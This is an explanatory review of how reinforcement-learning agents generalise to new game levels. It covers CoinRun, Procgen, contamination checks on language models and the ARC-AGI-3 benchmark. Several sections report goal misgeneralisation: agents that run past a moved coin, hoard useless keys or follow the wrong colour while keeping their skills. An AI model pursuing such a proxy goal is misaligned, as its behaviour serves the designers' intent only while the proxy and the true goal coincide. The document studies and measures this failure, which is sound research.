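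The formula assumes that the agent starts with accurate beliefs about the possible versions, but nobody can write those beliefs down for a real video game. Ghosh and colleagues therefore approximate them with LEEP, which trains four PPO policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalises disagreement between the policies. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

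In the original experiments on four Procgen games, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about equally well in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP's did not. The comparison by Zisselman and colleagues supports the results for Maze and Heist, but in Dodgeball LEEP scored 1.9 and PPO 2.2. LEEP also did very badly in several other games, including BossFight.

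### Exploring when an ensemble disagrees

Random actions are a slow way to explore a maze. Zisselman and colleagues' method, ExpGen, uses a policy trained specifically to explore. They train this explorer with PPO, but replace the game's reward with one for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen in the episode:

reward = log(distance from the current screen to a similar earlier screen)

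The comparison uses downscaled images and picks the k-th most similar earlier image, where k is fixed. The explorer has memory, which helps it avoid places it has already visited. It also learns to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the reward.

The explorer generalised much better than agents trained on the game's own reward. With 200 training levels, its generalisation gap was 1.7 per cent in Maze, 8.5 per cent in Jumper and 4.3 per cent in Miner, compared with 38.8, 27.5 and 13.1 per cent for the other agents. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a route to a reward is easy to memorise, while exploration is more varied.

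ExpGen combines the explorer with ten agents, each trained separately on the game's reward. At every step on a new level, each of the ten picks an action. If enough of them pick the same one, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps. The random length helps prevent a loop in which the explorer leaves a square and the other agents immediately agree to go back.

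These are mean scores for PPO and for ExpGen built from PPO agents:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, new levels | ExpGen, training | ExpGen, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Jumper | 8.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Leaper | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
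| Plunder | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The results for Heist and Maze are the most impressive, because methods that target appearance had barely improved on PPO there. In BigFish, ExpGen doubled PPO's score but was far behind IDAAC's 18.5. ExpGen made little difference in Miner and Dodgeball, and scored lower than PPO in Leaper and Plunder. When Zisselman and colleagues built ExpGen from IDAAC agents instead, it scored 23.6 in Plunder, barely above the 23.3 that IDAAC scored alone. Exploration is probably most useful when the agent can look around safely, as in a maze, where a wrong turn only wastes time. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploring is risky where a wrong action can cause a disaster.

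#### Was the skill there all along?

The clearest evidence that an agent has already learned something useful for new levels comes from changing only how it chooses its actions. Keshari's Miner agents, for example, did worse than chance on new levels with greedy actions but much better than chance with sampled ones. Their networks were the same in both cases, so they must already have contained something useful for new levels. Similarly, in the guessing game, the agent's ranking of the labels was useful even when its first choice was wrong. ExpGen provides less clear evidence that the PPO agents could already solve new mazes.

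ExpGen adds a new policy with its own learned skill, so the original agents can't account for all of its success. In Heist, ExpGen also raised the score on training levels from 6.1 to 9.4, so the PPO agents hadn't fully learned those levels either. Maze is a clearer case, since the training score rose by only 0.5 while the score on new levels rose by 2.7.

Even in Maze, thorough exploration could make up for a lack of skill. A player who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of many mazes without understanding them, and Zisselman and colleagues used this rule to check how well their explorer covered a maze. But the explorer avoids the goal, so the PPO agents are probably responsible for the final steps. A researcher could test this by keeping the explorer and replacing the ten agents with random choices. If this solved nearly as many new mazes, there would be little reason to think that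 the PPO agents had learned much that carries over.

### What each explanation predicts

More than one explanation can apply to the same agent. For example, ten agents may disagree on a new level because each has memorised parts of the training levels in its own way. The table therefore gives the scores to expect if one explanation accounts for most of the failure. An altered training level keeps its original layout unless its table entry describes another change.

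| Explanation | Training levels | Altered training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent memorised its levels | High | Often high with sticky actions; low if the change hides what the agent recognises or takes it off its route | Low, even with familiar art and matched difficulty |
| It never learned the training levels | Near the random floor | Near the random floor | Near the random floor |
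| The new level is harder | High | High unless the change adds difficulty | High at matched difficulty and lower as difficulty rises, for specialists too |
| A mechanic was missing from training | High | Low once the researcher adds the mechanic | High without the mechanic; low with it, though specialists can do well |
| Only the art changed | High | Low with new art | High with familiar art, low with new art |
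| The agent reached an unpractised situation | High | Low from unusual starting points | Good progress until it gets stuck, and again once a player takes it past that point |
| It committed to an uncertain guess | High | High if the agent still knows what to do | Low with fixed choices, higher if it samples actions or explores when unsure |

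## Reasons for passing a new level other than the intended skill

In every ordinary CoinRun level, the coin is at the far right. An agent that goes for coins and one that just runs right therefore earn the same reward on the training levels and on every held-out level the generator can build. Cobbe and colleagues' best agents collected the coin on 98 per cent of new levels. That is strong evidence that they hadn't memorised their training levels, but it doesn't show that they were going for the coin.

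Testing on more seeds can't separate the two ways of playing, so the researcher has to build levels that the usual generator never produces.

### The CoinRun goal experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with a coin always beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

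Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation, but its behaviour leads somewhere other than the reward. They contrast it with a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent took the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A script that ignored the screen and chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right took it in 55.50 per cent, only 3.6 points less. With so many levels, chance can't explain the difference, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one of their examples, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in view behind it.

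A better control is to make the coin invisible and test the same agent again, since any coins it then takes must be accidents. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization*, in a replication that used a different training algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents' average reward hardly changed when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a small effect on them.

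When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often, and doing so in more levels reduced this further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level. Their agents went for coins anywhere in a level, including far to the left of where coins had appeared in training.

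Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the original agents were running right or heading for the end wall. They built levels with a wall that the character could pass through. The agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they passed through it and kept going right.

The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. Across 950 images from different parts of the levels, a visible coin had no significant effect on the estimate. The policy and the value estimate shared most of their network but had learned different regularities, so a researcher can't use the value estimate to work out where the policy will go.

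### Corners, keys and colours

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. In one experiment, they trained an agent with cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on the corner unless the region was quite large. Varying the reward's position only near its usual place, as Shah and colleagues did in CoinRun, may therefore not be enough in every game.

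In another experiment, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

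*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a related effect in an agent run by a language model. The agent solved every grid world in which it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour.

In the last of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent had learned to pursue a colour or a shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, and the agent could not have learned from training whether colour or shape mattered.

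Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in this comparison in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Shrinking the picture to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Most of the first 100 still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

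The likely reason is that a screen makes yellow from red and green light, and the network receives the red, green and blue values separately. An agent that learned to find the yellow line by its green values would go for a green line, while one that used the red values would go for the yellow gem. The 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. A test on one agent therefore may not show which feature another will follow, even if both play equally well. In a later set of 512 agents, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still playing capably.

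Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually affected agents' choices more than colour did. Their pictures were 128 by 128 pixels, which may have made shapes easier to tell apart, though the mazes differed in other ways too. They trained 108 agents to reach either one kind of object or two kinds in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and, for 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the scoring, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

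After training on the second object, an agent was often still attracted to features of the first. Brown and Young also built a simple model that accurately predicts an agent's choices in these mazes from its training history. To build such a model for a more complex game, a researcher would first have to work out which features to include.

### Changing one feature at a time

A researcher who suspects that an agent follows the wrong feature can take one that always accompanied the reward in training, change it alone, and see what the agent does. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level always went together. The table compares two agents, one that goes for coins and one that runs right:

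| | At the end of the level | In the middle of the level |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin there** | Both agents take the coin | The first agent goes to the coin; the second takes it only if it is in the way |
| **No coin there** | The first agent has no reason to go there; the second goes anyway | Both agents pass through |

In an ordinary level, the coin is at the end, and the two agents behave alike throughout the middle and the end. If the coin is moved to the middle, they behave differently both there and at the end.

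The researcher should build each held-out level twice with the same layout, once with the coin at the end and once with it elsewhere. The agent then plays the changed version with the coin visible and with it invisible. For each episode, the researcher records whether the agent took the coin, reached the end without it, or did neither. These are invented results for three agents on the changed levels:

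| Agent | Took the visible coin | Took the invisible coin | Reached the end without the visible coin | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 57% | 38% | 4% |
| B | 94% | 57% | 2% | 4% |
| C | 31% | 30% | 9% | 60% |

Agent A ignores the coin and agent B goes for it. Agent C fails most of the changed levels altogether. If agent C did well when the coin was at the end of the level, the change has disrupted its play, and the result is weak evidence of what it was following.

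The invisible coin matters because agents often reach a coin by accident. In a small maze, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference for one object over another. Placing the coin well off the usual path, such as on a high platform, reduces these accidents.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to tell a misdirected agent from one that has lost its skills. Take the agent's path through the level, τ, and calculate two probabilities:

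p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or rule. If the first probability is larger on average but the reward is low, the agent is acting purposefully towards the wrong goal. On a 20 by 20 grid, this method assigned scripted paths to an old goal position a 0.9999 probability of being purposeful, and mostly random wandering a probability of 0.07.

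Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger games. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that their definition does not specify what counts as low reward. For a game like CoinRun, counting how episodes end is more practical.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a policy in the form of a decision tree, which a person can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the policy suited only this arrangement, and the agent got stuck once the goal or the lava moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck is closer to what Langosco and colleagues call a capability failure.

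### Training by minimax regret

Moving the coin in a few training levels works if the designer already suspects that the agent will run right. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that doesn't require the designer to know the wrong goal in advance. It uses regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible return on a level:

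regret(π, L) = best possible return on L − R(π, L)

Ordinary training maximises the average return over the training levels. Minimax regret training instead minimises the policy's largest regret on any level.

Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner averages at least 0.99, so ordinary training may stop there. But in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse can score 0 when 1 was possible, which is a regret of 1. A program that picks training mazes for their high regret will keep choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

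Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that follows the wrong goal can still come within a small tolerance of the best average return in training, if the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than that tolerance. This shows that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. They also prove that, in contrast, any policy within the same tolerance of the best minimax regret is within that tolerance of the best average return on any mix of the available levels. This second result holds when the policy has full information about the level, and a weaker version holds when it doesn't.

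Experiments tested the idea in three grid worlds, varying the share of separating levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents that followed the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. In the grid world where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent, and some worked with fewer separating levels. The most advanced of these methods was robust in all three grid worlds at every share above zero.

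That version relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible return on each level, which few real games allow. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. This can badly underestimate the regret, since an agent that has never found the right strategy has no high return to compare with. In the world with keys and chests, one regret-based method that used this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

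The method also has to find separating levels. When there were none to begin with, it worked only if the level-editing program could create some. The reward must also be correct on those rare levels, where a designer is perhaps most likely to have made a mistake.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, that learning can stall when some regret is impossible to remove, for instance because the agent can't see something it needs to know. Once the agent has reduced its regret as far as possible on the worst levels, the program keeps choosing those levels, so the agent stops improving on others where it could still learn. The researchers propose a refined objective and an algorithm, ReMiDi, with which agents kept learning in their experiments.

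Armstrong and colleagues addressed the CoinRun problem with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. It used pictures from 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward information, to produce two guesses about what the reward was for. A person chose the right one, and the agent trained on levels with moved coins for another 100,000 steps using that guess as its reward. It then took the coin in 71.70 per cent of new levels. An agent trained to maximise the average of the two guesses, with no human choice, took it in 65.42 per cent. Both are clear improvements, but these agents had practised with moved coins, so their scores aren't comparable with the original agent's zero-shot score.

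*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lets a CoinRun agent ask for help when it is uncertain, and measures how performance depends on how often it asks. This may prevent some mistakes, but an agent that confidently runs past the coin would not ask for help.

### Habits that work without looking

An agent can also pass a new level with a habit that ignores the screen, such as running right and jumping. If the habit clears half of all levels, as blind play does in Procgen's CoinRun, a skilled agent is at most twice as likely to pass a held-out level as an agent with the habit, so a single pass is weak evidence of skill. The habit is neither memorisation nor learned behaviour, because it doesn't depend on having trained on that level or on what is on the screen.

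Hiding the obstacles directly tests whether an agent reacts to them. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent on CoinRun for about two billion steps, then made the buzzsaws invisible. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 32.20 per cent, so it had been reacting to the buzzsaws when it could see them. It still finished about two thirds of the levels, but many of those may have had no buzzsaw in the way.

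### Near-duplicate levels

A new seed can produce a level the agent has already seen in training. Suppose a generator joins nine rooms, arranged three by three, so that there is exactly one route between any two of them. Only 192 such layouts exist. If all are equally likely, and the start and goal never move, an agent trained on 500 seeds will already have seen about 93 per cent of the layouts it gets in the test. An agent that memorised every layout it saw in training would pass nearly all the test levels.

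In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and Elbers (2025) used a small maze game from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The game has few distinct levels, so they added random noise to the numbers the agent receives, ensuring that its observations never exactly matched those from training. The noise did not change the mazes themselves, however, so a memorised solution could well still work.

Before testing, a researcher can remove any held-out level whose layout exactly matches a training level. Near-copies are harder to define, but the researcher can count how many squares differ between each held-out level and the closest training level, then report scores separately for close and distant levels. If the agent does well only on the close levels, it may be relying on memorised layouts.

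### Repeated tuning on the same test levels

Researchers can also fit their methods to the held-out levels, even if no agent trains on them. Choosing the setting that scores best on those levels exaggerates its score, just as choosing the best checkpoint does. Scoring the chosen setting again on fresh levels removes the bias.

Moulin and Elbers faced a choice of this kind when they changed PPO to improve generalisation. They tried several strengths for the change, between 0 and 2, and chose the one that raised the generalisation score most. They then compared the new method with ordinary PPO on levels with different seeds from those behind their earlier predictions. They don't say whether those levels were also separate from the ones they used to choose the strength. If the levels overlapped, the comparison slightly favours the new method.

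### Looking inside a CoinRun agent

Researchers might not need to guess which feature to change if they could see what a network responds to. Hilton and colleagues developed a way to do this for CoinRun by grouping the activity of a middle layer into features, finding the parts of the screen that activated each one, and calculating how each affected the value estimate and the policy. Some features responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies.

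They then trained agents on different numbers of levels, with two training runs for each number. Two researchers judged whether each agent's features focused consistently on one kind of object and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. These are averages over the two runs, with the range of the four individual ratings:

| Training levels | Training levels finished | New levels finished | Interpretable features | Range of ratings |
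|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Features became much easier to interpret over roughly the same range of training-level counts in which the agents learned to play new levels. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training levels force a network to learn general features, and that people find these easier to understand, but they call this "highly unproven". The ratings were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. At 100 levels, the ratings ranged from 4 to 53 per cent, so this measure can't yet replace a held-out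 score.

Editing the network gives stronger evidence that a feature does what it seems to do. Hilton and colleagues edited their main agent's weights to blind it to buzzsaws. It then lost 12.76 per cent of levels to them, up from 0.37 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. But it lost far more when the buzzsaws were actually invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 parts of a maze agent's network that track the cheese, and showed that editing them could redirect the agent. Moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably, so here too the edits missed some of what the network used.

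Finding a feature that detects coins also doesn't show that the agent goes for coins. Hilton and colleagues' published agent had such a feature, and its value estimate appeared to depend on coins. Yet when the coin is elsewhere in the level, this agent also runs past it to the end, unless it hits the coin by chance. That test used Procgen's version of CoinRun, which differs slightly from the version the agent trained on. Inspecting the network is a good way to find features to test, but for now only the behavioural test shows which ones the agent follows.

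### Predicting the held-out score from weights

Moulin and Elbers tried to predict an agent's held-out score from its network weights, without running it on test levels. For CoinRun, they trained 3,000 agents on 20 levels each and scored every agent on 500 new levels. They then trained a second network to predict those scores. One version took the agent's weights as input, and another took summaries of each layer, such as the variance and the largest weight. They did the same for the MiniGrid maze game, with each agent trained on a single level.

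These are the correlations between predicted and measured scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship:

| Game | From the weights | From summaries of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 0.941 | 0.885 |
| CoinRun | 0.423 | 0.568 |

The MiniGrid correlations are high, but the noisy copies of familiar mazes make it less clear what the scores measure. In CoinRun, even the better correlation means the predictions explain only about a third of the variation between agents (0.568² = 0.32). That may be enough to choose promising agents for a proper test, but not to replace the test.

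The CoinRun agents had also trained for only 150,000 steps, less than a thousandth of the training in Cobbe and colleagues' main experiment. The predictor might not work on agents that play well, or on networks with a different design. Preparing it required 3,000 agents with measured held-out scores, so it saves work only when there are many similar agents to assess.

Moulin and Elbers also added the predicted score to PPO's training objective. Over 30 training runs in each game, the resulting agents scored higher on new levels on average. This suggests that the predicted score contains useful information, although the way they chose its weight in the objective may have exaggerated the gain.

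A predictor of agents' scores that learns only from levels where the coin is at the end would give the same score to an agent that goes for coins and one that runs right, even if it predicted scores on such levels perfectly. To predict which of the two an agent does, the predictor would need to learn from scores on levels where the coin has been moved.

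## Agents whose training data is unknown

A CoinRun agent starts with random weights, so the researcher knows every level it has seen. Developers train large language models, and related models that also take in images, on huge amounts of text and pictures before researchers use them, and rarely publish a full list of this data. Walkthroughs, maps and screenshots of famous games are easy to find online. If a researcher withholds a Super Mario Bros. stage and trains such a model on the others by reinforcement learning, the model's earlier training data may still have included material about the withheld stage.

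Some developers deliberately train on game footage. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a game-playing model on 40,000 hours of public gameplay video from more than 1,000 games, using a program that recovers the players' actions from the footage. A model trained this way could learn the route through a level without having played it.

Such a model may therefore have memorised a level before reinforcement learning begins. Knowing exactly where the pits are on one stage counts as memorisation, but knowing that mushrooms help Mario doesn't, because that applies to any stage.

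### Checks for contamination

Test material that appears in a model's training data is called contamination. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) scored 13 language models on six well-known games and included two checks for contamination on stage 1-1 of Super Mario Bros.

In the first check, six models each tried 15 times to put the stage's first ten frames back in order after they had been shuffled. OpenAI's o3 placed 31 per cent correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 per cent, compared with 9 per cent expected from guessing. Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher overall, but the correlation of about 0.7 was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that visual contamination is negligible. With only six models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant, so the check could easily have missed a real link. A model might also order the frames from ordinary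 visual clues without having memorised the stage, or know where the pits are and still order the frames badly.

The second check compared the models' written descriptions of the stage with the one on MarioWiki, a fan encyclopedia. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, o3's description scored 0.75 and the others scored lower. MarioWiki's own descriptions of stages 1-1 and 1-2 scored 0.84 against each other, so *lmgame-Bench* concludes that the models had not memorised the layout. But two pages from the same wiki share a style, so a model that had memorised the layout could still score below 0.84.

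A more useful test is whether a model's description of level 1-1 is closer to the real 1-1 than to the real 1-2. For o3, the two similarity scores were almost the same (0.753 and 0.749). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's description of 1-1 was clearly closer to the real 1-1 (0.68 against 0.56), but its description of 1-2 was also closer to the real 1-1 (0.75 against 0.63). The measure doesn't seem to distinguish layouts well enough to settle the question.

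The clearest sign of contamination came from Ace Attorney, a courtroom game played mostly through text. Eleven models tried to reproduce parts of the script, and the closer they came to the original, the higher they tended to score in the game (correlation 0.77). More capable models might be better at both. The researchers then replaced the names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", paraphrased the story, and told the models to forget the game and give reasons for each action. Afterwards the correlation was 0.62 and no longer significant, and the paper reports that it disappeared. Judging by the p-value, however, the 0.62 comes from only six models. Before the changes, the correlation in a subset of six models was 0.87, so it fell but may well not have disappeared.

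### Comparing a model with itself before training

These checks can reveal strong contamination, but they can't show that a model has never seen a level. It is more reliable to score the same model on the held-out levels before and after reinforcement learning. Whatever it remembered from earlier training was there both times, so that knowledge alone can't explain an improvement. (Reinforcement learning could still teach the model to make better use of what it remembered.)

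*lmgame-Bench* reports an experiment of this kind with Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion weights. The researchers trained it on small Sokoban puzzles, where the player pushes a box onto a target, and tested it on other tasks. They did this once with prompts that asked the model to write out its reasoning first, and once with prompts that asked for a direct answer. These are success rates in per cent, with the same kind of prompt in training and testing:

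| Task | Untrained, reasoning | Trained, reasoning | Untrained, direct | Trained, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 by 6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| Sokoban, 8 by 8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 12.9 |
| Tetris, one block type | 9.0 | 17.6 | 1.6 | 34.4 |
| Online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 37.9 | 43.8 |

When the model was prompted to reason, training doubled its score on 6 by 6 Sokoban. But the untrained model scored 21.1 when it answered directly, and with 256 test puzzles the difference between 21.1 and 24.6 could easily be chance. In online shopping, asking for reasoning lowered the untrained model's score by 31 points, far more than training raised it. So the model probably learned, in part, how to cope with the prompt. The improvement in Tetris is better evidence of transfer, since it appears with both prompts. Scores on school mathematics problems didn't improve.

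### Training on one game and testing on 34

Two studies from 2026 tested transfer on a larger scale. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Move?*, trained three sizes of Qwen3.5, a model that handles images and text, on just 1,024 positions from 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles. From each position they tried every move, let the untrained model play on until it had made ten moves in all, and recorded the points gained. They did this four times per move and averaged the results. If Q(a) is the average for move a, its reward in training was

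reward(a) = (Q(a) − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

so the best move in each position earned 1 and the worst earned 0. They then tested the models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, with three runs per task. Progress is how far a model got towards the task's target, and all figures are percentages:

| Model size | Progress before | Progress after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 13.3 | 36.9 | 3.7 | 13.9 |
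| 4 billion weights | 11.3 | 40.5 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| 9 billion weights | 28.8 | 41.8 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

2048 seems to be one of the 34 games, but if each game has five tasks, 2048 could account for at most about 3 points of any gain. The rest must come from something that works in other games.

What the models learned may be fairly basic. A response that wasn't a legal move earned nothing in training, so training strongly favoured answers in the right form. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model made less progress than the 2-billion-parameter one, which suggests it was failing for reasons other than poor strategy. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a trained model switches to moving right when moving down no longer changes the board. Habits like these help in almost any game. Training another copy with the same reward for every legal move would show how much of the gain came from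 learning which moves are good.

### Walkthroughs of the held-out levels

In the other study, Shi and colleagues trained a model on five levels of Super Mario Land and held out five. Reinforcement learning raised the average distance on the training levels from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. They hand-picked ten starting points in each held-out level, and the trained model did 41.5 per cent better from these than the original model. The improvement was 32.2 per cent from hand-picked points in the training levels and 23.1 per cent on the 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., a different game.

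When the model started from an unusual point, the gain was therefore at least as large on held-out levels as on familiar ones. From the normal start of the training levels, the trained model got more than five times as far as the original. Some of that much larger gain may depend on practised routes, though results from different starting points aren't directly comparable.

But the held-out levels weren't new to the model. Before the reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 frames from two walkthrough videos that covered all ten levels. Another model had written a description and a suggested move for each frame. This stage alone didn't improve play on the training levels, so it probably didn't teach the model a route, but it made the later reinforcement learning more effective. Shi and colleagues also trained a version without the walkthroughs, which reached 1,355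 on the training levels. Its held-out score is the better test of generalisation.

### ARC-AGI-3

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by testing on unpublished games. ARC-AGI-3, the main current test of this kind, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI. It has 135 original puzzle games, played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

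The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the games are divided:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing companies' models over the internet |
| Fully private | 55 | The ARC Prize competition |

Scores on the public games mean little. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying recordings of human players. The private games use mostly different mechanics, because models may have been trained on material that resembles a public set. For instance, when the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC puzzle set, the model's reasoning used that set's colour code, which nobody had given it.

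The semi-private games have to pass through the computers of the company whose model is being tested. ARC Prize requires companies not to keep the games, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It at first declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms required data retention, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. ARC Prize also monitors the difference between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage. That difference is hard to interpret because ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as the easier set, while its testing policy describes them as the harder one.

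Keeping the test games secret prevents an agent from memorising them, but a company could still generate thousands of similar games and train the agent on those. The foundation counts this as overfitting to the test. In the terms used for Procgen, it would be closer to learned behaviour, because the agent would never have seen the test games. Such training would weaken only the claim that the agent can adapt to something unlike its training.

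#### Learning from one level to the next

Each game has several levels, played in order. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. An agent's score on a level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number a typical successful human player needed, with a cap for agents that beat the human. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5, so an agent that finishes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40 per cent.

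ARC-AGI-3 is not a strict zero-shot test, because the agent has to learn during play. Its weights stay fixed, but it can carry what it learns on level one into level two. Under Kirk and colleagues' rule against learning between episodes, the test would be zero-shot only if a whole game counted as one episode. In effect, each game has its own training and held-out levels, and the score measures how quickly the agent gets from the training levels to the held-out ones. Every action counts from the start, so a script like JERK, which finds a good route through repeated attempts, would score very badly.

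#### Scores during 2026

At launch in March, the best of the four leading models the foundation tested scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 per cent.

That score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

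The competition uses the fully private games, which never go to an outside company. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry scored 72.56 per cent on them. Entrants build their systems specifically for these games, so this score isn't comparable with those of general-purpose models.

### How the surrounding software changes a score

To play a game, a language model needs software that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and controls what information it keeps from one move to the next. Researchers call this software a harness.

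A harness can do some of the work of playing a game. In Sokoban, the *lmgame-Bench* harness reads the positions of walls and boxes from the game's internal data and gives them to the model as text, so the model doesn't have to find them in a picture. It can also supply a record of recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes. With this help, o3's Sokoban score rose from 2 to 8. Across all the games, the share of runs that beat random play was 60 per cent without the harness and 87 per cent with it.

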